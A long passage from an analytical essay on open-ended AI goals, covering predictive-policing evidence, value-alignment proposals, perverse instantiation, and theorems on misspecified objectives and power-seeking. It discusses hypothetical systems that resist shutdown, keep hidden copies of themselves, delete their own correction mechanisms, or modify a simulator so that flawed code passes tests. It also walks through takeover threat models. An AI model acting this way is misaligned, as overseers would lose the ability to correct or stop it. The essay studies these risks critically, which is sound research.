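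Mohler et al. (2015) ran the most favourable trial, working with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. They used a model developed for earthquake aftershocks, since one burglary often leads to others nearby. It predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as a dedicated analyst. Patrols that followed the model's forecasts reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols that followed the analysts' forecasts had no significant effect. However, R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* points out that several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol, the company that sold the software.

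Independent trials were less encouraging. According to the R Street Institute, a randomised trial by the research organisation RAND in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. A trial in Philadelphia randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups. Officers in the first group were told about the predicted areas at roll-call, marked cars patrolled those areas in the second, unmarked cars patrolled them in the third, and the fourth had no access to the software. Property crime fell by an estimated 31% where marked cars patrolled, but the areas were so small and had so few crimes that the trial could not reliably distinguish a real effect from chance. The other approaches made no meaningful difference. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that grades such programmes, rates the Philadelphia one "No Effects".

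A trial in Pittsburgh suggests that what officers do with a forecast matters as much as the forecast. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) reports that foot patrols led to small but significant reductions in serious violence, while car patrols led to none. Adding more patrols would bring diminishing gains and a growing risk of over-policing residents. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe said more generally that police need both accurate predictions and a well-run response.

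Even the 7.4% result would be hard to detect in ordinary crime figures. In the town with 1,000 offences, a fall of 7.4% leaves 926, of which the police record 370 if victims still report 40%. They would also record 370 if offences stayed at 1,000 but reporting fell from 40% to 37%. A randomised trial can avoid this problem if reporting changes equally in both groups. An AI system that ran policing for a whole country might have no comparison group, and its decisions would affect how many people called the police.

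Crime records can also make the forecasts wrong. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of drug dealing, but police patrol only the first and so record far more of it there. A program that learns from these records will recommend more patrols in the first neighbourhood, where police will then find more dealing, so the forecast will appear correct every month. Burglary records are less prone to this because victims report most of the burglaries that police know about.

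Programs that made predictions about people had a worse record. In 2013 Chicago's police drew up a list of those at highest risk of gun violence and sent the names to local commanders. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to be victims of a shooting, but the police were more likely to arrest them for one. The pilot had given officers little guidance on how to help the people listed.

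The journalists Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of The Markup checked 23,631 predictions that PredPol's software made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018, and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the right type. Each prediction covered a small area for a single shift, when most places have no crime at all, so the low match rate doesn't by itself show that the software predicts badly. A fairer test would compare the software's hits with those of an analyst given the same number of guesses, as Mohler et al. did.

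Governments are still pursuing crime prediction. In August 2025 the British government announced funding for an AI crime map of England and Wales, which it wants working by 2030. The map would combine data from police, councils and social services to forecast where offences such as theft and knife crime will happen. Britain's Ministry of Justice has also studied whether official data could improve predictions of who will commit murder, though it described this as research only.

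Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime, and the ban does not generally cover forecasts of where crime will happen. The law rests on a value judgement that accuracy alone can't settle. Even if a program could identify future offenders fairly well, many Europeans would object to treating people as suspects before they had done anything. The goal of reducing crime, given on its own, would provide an AI system with no reason to take that objection into account.

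### Whose version of the goal

Someone has to decide what the system should count as less hunger or less crime. The philosophers Price and Vold observe that people are confused and divided about their ideals, which may also differ between communities. They add that people often fail to live up to them, so a machine that copied human behaviour would copy those failures too. It might, for instance, learn to ignore the suffering of strangers.

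Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, made an influential proposal in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argues that developers should not try to discover the one true morality and build it into a machine. Even if they found it, they would be imposing it on billions of people who reasonably believe something else. They should look instead for fair principles that people with different values could each accept for their own reasons. He considers three ways to find them:

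- Look for principles that different moral and religious traditions already share. Human rights are the leading candidate.
- Ask what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. A person who might turn out to be a burglary victim, a resident of a heavily patrolled street or an innocent suspect would have reason to take all three seriously.
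- Combine people's actual views through voting or some other fair procedure.

The first method has a good starting point for hunger, because governments of many kinds have endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes a right to adequate food. But this agreement may be too general to guide a system with a great deal of freedom. A minister who bans grain exports and a minister who condemns the ban can both sincerely support the right to food. On crime, almost everyone accepts both a right to safety and a right to privacy, but people disagree about how many surveillance cameras to install. Gabriel's other methods can give an answer where shared principles don't, but people then have to agree on the method. Someone who loses a worldwide vote on drug laws, for example, may object to the whole world having a vote.

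Thin principles are still useful because they can rule out starving a region to improve the average, or jailing people for crimes they might commit. But they are much less useful to a system that must decide thousands of questions the principles don't address.

Yudkowsky made a more ambitious proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He argued that a superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In one of his examples, a man who wants a diamond asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who understands what he wants will give him box B. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to moral and political wishes. The system would work out how each person's wishes would change with better information and longer reflection, then act where the results largely agreed and hold back where they remained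 far apart.

One attraction of the idea is that the system would not have to wait for people to change their minds. Voters who favour long prison sentences because they believe that these deter crime, for example, might change their view if they learned otherwise. Another attraction is that the system would not fix the opinions of 2004, or of a few programmers, for all time. If someone in ancient Athens had built a superintelligence to enforce his city's values, it might still be enforcing slavery. Yudkowsky has since said that the proposal is too complicated for anyone's first attempt at such a system.

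Nobody knows whether people's wishes would converge. Two well-informed people might still disagree about punishment after a thousand years of thought, and their conclusions might depend on which arguments they heard first. Yudkowsky's rule of holding back keeps the system from taking sides, but holding back also harms people, such as those who starve in a siege the system could have broken.

An even bigger difficulty is that people could not check the system's answer. Under Gabriel's proposal, a town's refusal to accept a new policing plan counts as evidence that the plan is unacceptable. Under Yudkowsky's, the system could reply that the townspeople would support the plan if they understood it better. That might be true, but a system that was mistaken about their wishes, or had aims of its own, could give the same reply.

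## The case against: a fixed goal and a very capable system

The classic case against open-ended goals rests on what people forget to mention when they state a goal. People argue over hunger and crime because they want different things, but the case would apply even if everybody wanted the same thing.

### Wishes and servants

The idea is much older than computers. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food and family turned to gold too. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) treats his wish as a badly specified instruction to maximise gold production. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death at work. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, remarks that people who get three wishes from a genie always use the third to undo the first two. According to Koch, Russell regrets that his 1990s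 textbook, which shaped the field, missed what he calls the "King Midas problem".

Marvin Minsky (1984), one of the founders of AI research, applied such tales to computers in his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*. He predicted that programmers would one day state what they wanted and leave "intention-understanding programs" to write the code. He thought this would be a relief but also dangerous, because the more freedom people give a servant to choose the means, the more likely they are to discover too late that the servant misinterpreted their goals. He added that people fool themselves when they say they know what they want but can't quite express it. Their wishes are mixed and partly in conflict, so they don't have a finished instruction that only needs better wording.

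A genie in a folk tale often twists the wish out of spite, but the argument about AI doesn't require spite. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a closer comparison in Amelia Bedelia, a housekeeper in a series of children's books. When her employers tell her to put the lights out, she unscrews the bulbs and leaves them on the doorstep, and when they ask her to dust the furniture, she sprinkles dust on it. Unlike Amelia Bedelia, though, a superintelligence would presumably understand its instructions.

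### Perverse instantiation

Bostrom calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation, in which a system meets the wording of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *Superintelligence 12*, part of the same reading guide as Grace's summary of oracles and genies, gives his example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile. The easiest way to get smiles may be to interfere with people's facial muscles or brain chemistry, which does nothing to improve their lives. Bostrom agrees that a superintelligence would know what its makers meant, but he thinks this knowledge would make no difference, because its goal is to produce smiles and not to carry out their intentions.

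*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) illustrates the gap between understanding an intention and sharing it. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway. The comparison shows that such a gap can exist, but it is much weaker evidence about systems that learn from human writing and feedback. Defenders of these systems say that the systems pick up human intentions in a way that affects their behavior.

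Soares also examines a more careful version of the request to cure cancer, in which the system must find a process that removes cancerous cells from a human body without harming the person. The condition about harm protects only the patient who eventually receives the cure, so the goal still permits the system to steal resources, build so many robotic laboratories that they damage the biosphere, and kidnap people to test its treatments on.

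Soares has little faith in patches such as forbidding kidnapping, which is most people's first thought. He illustrates the problem with a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, who suggested training a simple program to recognise happy faces, voices and body language, then building an intelligent system to maximise the happiness that program recognised. Soares expects such a system to make huge numbers of cheap animatronic figures that imitate happy people. If its designers insist on real humans, it might drug people. If they forbid drugs, it might stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains directly. After each ban, the system would pursue the same goal by the next best method still allowed. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw in his proposal.

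Soares quotes a more general explanation from Russell. If the state of the world depends on many quantities and the goal mentions only some of them, a system that maximises the goal will often push the others to extremes, since doing so doesn't set back the goal and may advance it a little. For instance, a laboratory might have 100 staff hours a week to divide between running experiments and checking on volunteers' health. If the goal counts only experiments, the best timetable spends all 100 hours on experiments and leaves no time for health checks.

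Mentioning health in the goal may not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a restaurant whose score rises with both the number of meals it serves and the satisfaction of its customers. The highest achievable score can still require sacrificing satisfaction completely. The laboratory has the same problem if an hour of experiments earns two points and an hour of health checks earns one, because the highest-scoring timetable is still 100 hours of experiments. A better goal would give the first few hours of health checks much more weight than later ones. A manager can set these weights correctly for a laboratory, but someone would have to do so for everything a superintelligence might affect.

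Real programs already find solutions that nobody foresaw. Soares describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best, to develop an oscillating circuit. The algorithm turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines. The result harmed nobody, but the researchers had not thought to exclude radio.

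Russell's best-known example is much darker. In the version the NZ Herald reports, a superintelligent system told to cure cancer reads all the literature and forms hypotheses, which it then needs to test. If the instruction is to find a cure as quickly as possible, Russell says in *'Yeah, we're spooked'* (2021), the system would probably give everyone alive tumours so that it could test millions of treatments at once.

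Giving everyone cancer would get around the slow trials that Amodei describes. To finish sooner, the system would have to run more trials at once, and the number of patients limits how many it can run. The plan would raise that number from tens of millions to about eight billion. The scenario is not very convincing as a forecast, because a system able to do this could probably learn about tumours in an easier way. But the instruction gives the system no reason to reject the plan. The words "as quickly as possible" make this worse, because they make every day saved a gain without limiting what the system may do to save it.

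Goals to reduce something can have an even simpler flaw. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* considers a system that must minimise human suffering over time. Since people will always suffer in some way, the best plan by that measure is to end the human race as soon as possible. The same plan would also achieve the goal of reducing crime.

A definite stopping point doesn't necessarily help. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. When the job looks finished, the agent can still check again to become slightly more certain that there are ten, and it gains nothing by stopping. A participant in the reading guide's online discussion thinks the remedy is obvious. The system should be told to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or disturbing the world. The participant argues that a system that couldn't understand the second part of this instruction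 couldn't understand the first part either. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a machine would understand the goal but not the limits placed on it. But making even ten paperclips disturbs the world slightly, so someone has to decide how much disturbance is too much. Setting that limit is harder for a cancer cure, which is supposed to change the world a great deal.

### Why the system would resist correction

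A system with a fixed goal has a reason to stop its operators from switching it off or changing that goal when a plan goes wrong. Suppose its only goal is to cure cancer, and it expects a 90% chance of success if it keeps running and a 30% chance if its operators switch it off. Avoiding shutdown raises the chance of a cure by 60 percentage points, so the system has a reason to stay on even if it doesn't fear death or enjoy power. Staying on is an instrumental goal, something it pursues because it helps with other goals. Money, computing power and spare copies of itself would help too.

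*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) sets out two claims behind Bostrom's version of this argument. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, so a system will not necessarily outgrow a bad goal as it becomes more intelligent. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, including self-preservation, self-improvement and resources. Russell defends a similar view and expects the system to seek resources without limit, which would bring it into conflict with people who need them.

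The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in *Superintelligence 12*, complains that such fears project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He says that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and he sees no reason for clever machines to want to depose anyone. Bostrom could accept nearly all of this, because the orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals, and the argument about shutdown begins with a goal that people supplied. Pinker has a good answer to the claim that intelligence produces ambition, but he doesn't explain why a machine that needs money to cure cancer wouldn't try to get it.

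A better reply is that the incentive may be weak or even reversed. If the operators plan to replace the system with a better one, shutdown could raise the chance of a cure, and the system would have a reason to cooperate. According to the reading guide, aversion to risk, short time horizons and goals that need few resources should all make a long campaign for resources less worthwhile. But curing cancer would take a lot of time and resources, so designers would have to build in some other limit.

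Changing the system's goal raises the same difficulty as switching it off. Soares describes a system that learns its values from examples and currently rates a world full of happy-looking animatronics highest. It might work out that further examples would lower that rating and lead it to make fewer animatronics. Judged by its current ratings, it would be better to delete the part of itself that learns from examples, which it could do. Its designers could lock the relevant code, but Soares doubts that a lock would hold against a system powerful enough to model and modify itself. He wants the system to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it and helps them do both. In 2015 he knew of no complete proposal for building such a system.

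Operators might not be able to shut the system down in time. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that if a person can think of pulling the plug, a system smarter than any person will have thought of it too. It could prepare by always keeping a copy of itself running somewhere else. If that is right, people can't rely on trial and error with a system capable of causing extinction, because they might not survive the first serious error.

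Training could produce this resistance even if nobody wrote a goal that required it. Maier, Maier and David (2025) point out in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that controls on a system rule out some actions that would have scored well. Training that rewards high scores therefore tends to favour systems that get around controls. Designers can also reward cooperation, but Maier and colleagues doubt that anyone can specify it reliably enough to cancel the effect.

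### A theorem about fixed goals

Stories about tumours and animatronics can't show how common such outcomes would be. Someone can always reply that a careful designer would have avoided that particular mistake, and most known cases of real programs exploiting a flawed goal were harmless. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to establish in general when a fixed goal leads to disaster. They study consequentialist objectives, which score only outcomes and not the actions that led to them. These objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

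The model has two reward functions that score every possible outcome. The true reward, r*, measures what the designer really wants, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is too complicated to write down, so the system maximises a proxy reward, r̂. The designer can write the proxy by hand or derive it from people's choices between pairs of outcomes, as companies do in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Once the proxy is fixed, the system learns how the world works and picks the plan with the highest expected proxy reward.

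Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the best average true reward that a plan can achieve if it contains no information about the world or the designer's wishes. In their example, an untrained neural network controls a humanoid robot, which falls over and does nothing useful but leaves the rest of the world as it was. The "primordial value" is the best average true reward when a very capable system maximises a reward function that has nothing to do with the designer's wishes. In this case the robot is superintelligent and rearranges the world to suit an arbitrary formula. They assume that the primordial value is close to zero and well below the contemporary value, which means that capable pursuit of the wrong goal is much worse than incompetence.

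Performance is catastrophic, on their definition, when the average true reward falls below a safety threshold, V†. The threshold may lie anywhere from slightly above the primordial value to the contemporary value, so "catastrophic" can include milder outcomes than the word suggests. With the threshold at the top of this range, a system that does slightly worse than the robot on the floor counts as catastrophic. Because the average is taken over possible worlds and possible wishes, catastrophic performance doesn't imply that every case goes badly.

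Marklund and colleagues give the example of a system that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The contemporary value is the value of the grid as its human managers run it now. Suppose the proxy rewards the system for fewer power cuts and for code that passes tests in a simulator. Most cuts happen because protective equipment shuts something down when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The system loosens the limits, which reduces cuts, and modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. The grid now looks more reliable but is at serious risk of a huge blackout. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer could close this loophole after spotting it, but they doubt that anyone could list all such loopholes in advance.

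### How much information a safe goal needs

Their main theorem gives the minimum information about the designer's wishes that the proxy must contain if the system is to reach the safety threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1 / p_att) × KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2))

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, meaning the number of bits the proxy carries about the true reward. The symbols on the right mean the following:

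- p_att is attainability, the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the worlds it might turn out to be in. The formula uses the outcome for which this chance is highest.
- V̄ is the primordial value, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case.
- Bern(*x*) stands for a coin that lands heads with probability *x*. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two such coins are. For coins with probabilities *a* and *b*, it equals *a* log₂(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log₂((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)).

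Suppose that V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01. If every outcome is worth either 1 or 0, this corresponds to about one good outcome in 2,700. The divergence is then 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits, which three yes-or-no answers could convey. Everything now depends on how much 1/p_att multiplies it:

| Highest attainability of any outcome | Minimum information if V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01 | Minimum information if V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.0001 |
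|---|---|---|
| 1 (certain) | 2.33 bits | 5.64 bits |
| One in a million | About 290 kilobytes | About 700 kilobytes |
| One in 10¹⁵ | About 290 terabytes | About 700 terabytes |

Dividing attainability by 100 makes the requirement 100 times as large, while dividing V̄ + σ̄/2 by 100 makes it only 2.4 times as large. In this example, the requirement therefore depends almost entirely on attainability. If attainability is one in a million, the designer needs to supply about as much information as the text of a short novel, which is feasible. If it is one in 10¹⁵, the designer needs to supply as much as a billion short novels. A choice between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so supplying that much information through such choices would take at least 2.3 quadrillion of them, or about 280,000 from every person alive.

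A restaurant example helps explain the multiplier. Suppose a diner must rank every dish in the world before knowing what the kitchen can make. The kitchen can make only one dish in a million, and the waiter will bring whichever of those the diner ranked highest. Putting one excellent dish at the top of the list is almost no use, because the kitchen probably can't make it. The diner needs a ranking that gives a good result for each of a million possible menus. Marklund and colleagues prove a simple case of the theorem in much the same way. They divide the outcomes at random into groups, only one of which will be attainable, and show that the proxy must contain enough information for every group.

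They think that a realistic requirement would be impossibly large. For a coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of the requests, data and logs it will ever receive. Their illustrative guesses are that specifying one such outcome might take terabytes, and that an adequate contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. If a single outcome did take terabytes, safe outcomes would be far rarer than one in 2,700. That could be true, since most conceivable strings of log entries are gibberish, but nobody has measured either quantity for a real system. A hospital therefore can't use the theorem to work out whether a safe version of "cure cancer" would take kilobytes or terabytes.

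### How realistic the assumptions are

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, a system that learned it was bad to give 1,000 people tumours would have learned nothing about giving them to 1,001. Nobody's preferences are like that, and any useful learning system would generalise from one case to the other.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and respond with a second theorem. They divide outcomes into cells. The true reward is the same throughout a cell but independent between cells, so learning about one outcome reveals the value of every outcome in its cell. The formula stays the same, except that p_att becomes the chance of reaching a cell. They argue that this chance may be no higher than before. If a plan always has a single predictable result, and similar outcomes are attainable in exactly the same worlds,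 a system can reach either everything in a cell or nothing in it.

This answer depends heavily on the assumption that similar outcomes are attainable in the same worlds. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable in one world in a million. If they are all attainable in the same worlds, the minimum stays at 290 kilobytes. If each is attainable independently of the others, there is a 63% chance that at least one is attainable, and the minimum falls to less than four bits. The true minimum is probably somewhere in between. "Cancer is curable and everything else is fine" describes an immense number of detailed futures, and it would be odd if a superintelligence could reach none of them in most worlds. A lower minimum wouldn't prove that a proxy is safe, because a proxy can contain plenty of information and still be wrong where it matters. But generalisation might help far more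 than Marklund and colleagues suggest. They call their treatment of it extreme and leave a fuller one for later.

The theorem also assumes that what people want is unrelated to what is attainable. But people already have many of the things they value, such as food and living relatives, and a system could often preserve these by leaving them alone. A proxy that strongly favoured familiar conditions might therefore make the system much safer using very little information, though it might also penalise a cure that changed a lot.

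Another strong assumption is that the system maximises its objective perfectly. Companies often stop training early or keep a model close to an earlier version of itself, and they commonly release it in a form that no longer learns from rewards. Marklund and colleagues concede that such a system is not explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective when people use it, and they leave open when it would be safe. Yet they write in their abstract that the results apply to any objective that modern industrial methods produce. Both statements can be true, because an objective might be dangerous to maximise even if no present system maximises it. The concession is more relevant to concerns about today's systems.

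Maier and colleagues are less reassured by imperfect training. They argue that limits on a model's size, data and computing power guarantee that it will depart from its objective, however well that objective is written. An image model, for example, may learn to recognise insects partly by the leaves behind them and then fail when an insect sits on something else. Imperfect training could make a system safer by making it pursue its objective less aggressively, but it could also produce a system that energetically pursues something nobody specified.

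None of these results cover objectives that score conduct directly. A designer could train a system to imitate human researchers, or penalise it for every experiment without consent, whatever the experiment achieved. A university's ethics board works in a similar way. However, a system that only imitates human researchers may not find a cure that has eluded them.

### When less capability gives better results

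The fully capable system in the model does badly because it maximises a flawed proxy so well. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a weaker system can do better than the contemporary value, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". This system begins with a mixture of default plans that contain no information about the world or the designer's wishes. It can shift towards plans with a higher proxy reward, but it is penalised for moving away from the mixture. A number λ, which they call optimisation pressure, sets how much the proxy counts relative to the penalty. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ will give an average true reward above the contemporary value. This requires only that some of the default plans sometimes turn out better than others.

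If a proxy is even weakly correlated with what the designer wants, plans that score higher on it will be slightly better on average, so selecting mildly for high scores helps. But selecting strongly mostly picks out the rare plans with the most extreme scores, including any that score well by exploiting a mistake.

Suppose there are a million ordinary plans with a proxy score of 0 and one disastrous plan with a score of 20. In the model, the probability of each plan is proportional to e raised to the power of λ times its score. At a λ of 0.1, the system chooses the disastrous plan about seven times in a million. At 0.5 it does so about 2% of the time, and at 1 it does so 99.8% of the time. A system tested at 0.5 could look fairly safe, but doubling λ would make it almost certain to choose the disastrous plan.

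Goldilocks' Law shows that a good setting exists, but not how to find it or how much better than useless the system would be. The proof also relies on a convenient proxy, the true reward scaled down plus random noise. A proxy with a systematic error, such as one built from the choices of people who like confident reports, might not offer the same benefit. Maier and colleagues think that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and they want to limit how far developers optimise general-purpose systems. Marklund and colleagues recognise that a system weakened in this way can also do less good. The largest benefits that Amodei and Bostrom describe come from very capable systems.

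### Learning what people want along the way

Marklund and colleagues also suggest that designers stop fixing the proxy in advance. The designer could watch the system work and give feedback, and the system could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn what the designer wants from its surroundings. In the restaurant example, this is like letting the diner see the menu before choosing. The diner then needs to rank only the dishes the kitchen can make, which removes the multiplier of a million. Marklund and colleagues have not proved that this kind of learning prevents catastrophe, and they leave that question to future research. Russell bases his proposal on a similar idea, a machine that remains uncertain about what people want and learns it while helping them.

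Learning during use works only if the system lets people correct it, and Soares's system had a reason to delete the part of itself that learned. The system also has to ask the right questions. Soares imagines one that asks its programmers about wind patterns in its first week and differences in elevation in its second. The programmers have long since lost interest by the time it asks whether happy-looking people need to have brains. A system told to cure cancer could ask thousands of sensible questions about cell cultures and dosages before it asked whether its test subjects had to be volunteers.

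## The reply that modern systems understand what people mean

A modern language model's training text includes a great deal of medical ethics, and the model can explain the rule that subjects of a medical trial must consent, the scandals behind it and the usual exceptions. Critics of the classic case think this undermines its frightening examples, which all involve a system that treats one short instruction as its only guide to conduct. The philosopher David Thorstad gives a careful version of this reply in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He also objects that the usual arguments slide from a modest claim about power to an extreme one, which would be a problem even if language models understood very little.

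### From useful power to catastrophic power

Thorstad's target is an argument that he takes from Carlsmith. In outline, people will soon be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong reasons to do so, but aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look good enough to use. Some of the misaligned agents will then seek power over people, until humanity as a whole has lost control. Defenders of the argument usually support the step about seeking power with the instrumental convergence thesis. Thorstad finds three claims of very different strength behind that label:

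- Goal Realization: power would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad argues that only Catastrophic Goal Pursuit would justify the fear of an AI takeover. He wants money because it would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because most people don't want to, not only because they expect to fail.

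This exposes a gap in the argument about shutdown, which assumed that a cure was the system's only goal. The system could also have the goal of not defying its operators. Suppose a cure is worth 100 points to it and defying them loses it 70. If staying on raises the chance of a cure by 60 percentage points, as before, avoiding shutdown gains the system 60 points on average but loses it 70, so it lets the operators switch it off.

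The weights could still be badly wrong, and Thorstad describes two ways this might happen. A system might give far too little weight to people losing control, which he calls catastrophic underweighting. Or it might give so much weight to something else that an achievable amount of it outweighs any objection to taking power, which he calls rapid swamping. For example, a system might count a million points against taking power and one point for each life it saves. Cancer kills nine million people a year, so if the system could deliver a cure only by taking power, the lives saved would outweigh the penalty in about six weeks.

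Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree, for example by valuing green tea slightly too highly. He denies that anyone has shown the misalignment will be extreme enough to cause underweighting or swamping on this scale. Much of the dispute is about who has the burden of proof. Thorstad argues that because governments and donors have given the danger a great deal of attention, the case for it needs to be correspondingly strong. But someone deciding whether to tell a superintelligence to cure cancer could reasonably ask for evidence that the weights are right before giving it that goal.

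### The tumour question put to GPT-4o

People who expect extreme misalignment often cite small programs that went wrong in training. In one of Thorstad's examples, designers rewarded a simulated gardener for having few visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another program, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad replies that many of these examples depend on very simple systems. A language model trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge can explain why hoarding keys misses the point of the game.

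He draws on the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023) that language models show consistently high moral understanding. As Thorstad reports their argument, this makes the models much less prone to exploit mistakes in how people word a goal. A designer who has to write the goal as a formula, such as "maximise the time people spend watching videos", will leave out nearly everything that matters. If the goal can be stated in English, the designer may be able to rely on the system to fill in the unstated conditions, as a competent colleague would.

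If that is right, the model might already have learned from human writing much of the information that Marklund and colleagues' theorem requires the objective to contain. But this knowledge helps only if it affects what the system tries to do.

Thorstad tested the idea on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he calls far from the best. He asked it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research, as in Russell's scenario. Its answer was that it would not, and that its goal would be "to eradicate suffering and save lives efficiently, not to create unnecessary harm".

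The answer is evidence against the view that a machine given those words would be unable to see what is wrong with the plan. It is much weaker evidence about what a capable system would do. Thorstad described the plan and asked the model for an opinion on it, which is an easier task than noticing the objectionable step in a long plan of its own. Russell had published his scenario in 2019, so the model's training text may well have included both the story and its lesson. Refusing also didn't set back any task, since the model had no laboratory to run and no deadline to meet. A harder test would give an agent a real task and a reason to take a forbidden shortcut.

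### A theorem about staying switched on

Some researchers have tried to put the fear of power-seeking on a firmer footing with mathematics. The best-known attempt is *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. As Thorstad presents it, they define the power of a state *s* as:

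Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V* is the total reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards if it acts as well as possible, with later rewards discounted. R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which is subtracted because power concerns only the future. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the ability to do well at whatever goal the agent happens to have.

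A small example shows how the theorem works. A hospital's AI system can switch itself off for good, or it can stay on and settle permanently into either testing drugs or reading scans. These three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 points per step, in an order we don't know, and anything it earns before settling is the same in every case. There are six possible orders:

| Being off | Testing drugs | Reading scans | Best choice |
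|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six orders, and being off is best in the other two. Swapping the rewards for being off and testing drugs turns each of those two into a different order in which staying on is best, so staying on must be best in at least as many orders as being off. If all six orders are equally likely, the formula gives being off a power of 2 and staying on a power of about 2.67, which is the average reward of the better activity still available. With 99 activities instead of two, staying on would be best in 99% of the orders.

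Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the futures open to an agent after one move include a relabelled copy of those open after another move, and no third move leads to either set. Then, for any starting set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour the move that keeps more options open as favour the other. Shutdown usually leaves an agent with only one future, so this comparison tends to favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that agents that care a lot about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense.

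Thorstad thinks this falls well short of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The kind of power the theorem describes is just as useful to an agent that wants to benefit humanity or save the whales. Even an agent that likes to keep its options open might want people around. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow points out that disempowering humanity could close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

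Thorstad also shows that designers could use this counting to their advantage. They could replace the single "off" state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If the hospital's system had ten ways of counting sheep instead of one way of being off, entering Dreamland would be best in ten out of every 12 orders. By the theorem's logic, most agents would then enter Dreamland, and the danger would be easy to fix. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would regard ten ways of counting sheep as much the same thing. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but if it is right, we can infer little about what an agent will do from the number of states, which also undermines the original conclusion about shutdown.

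Thorstad's last objection is that agents act on the values they have, not on rearrangements of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes a possible person, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more orderings that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. Training also selects some values over others, and Turner and colleagues' model does not include training.

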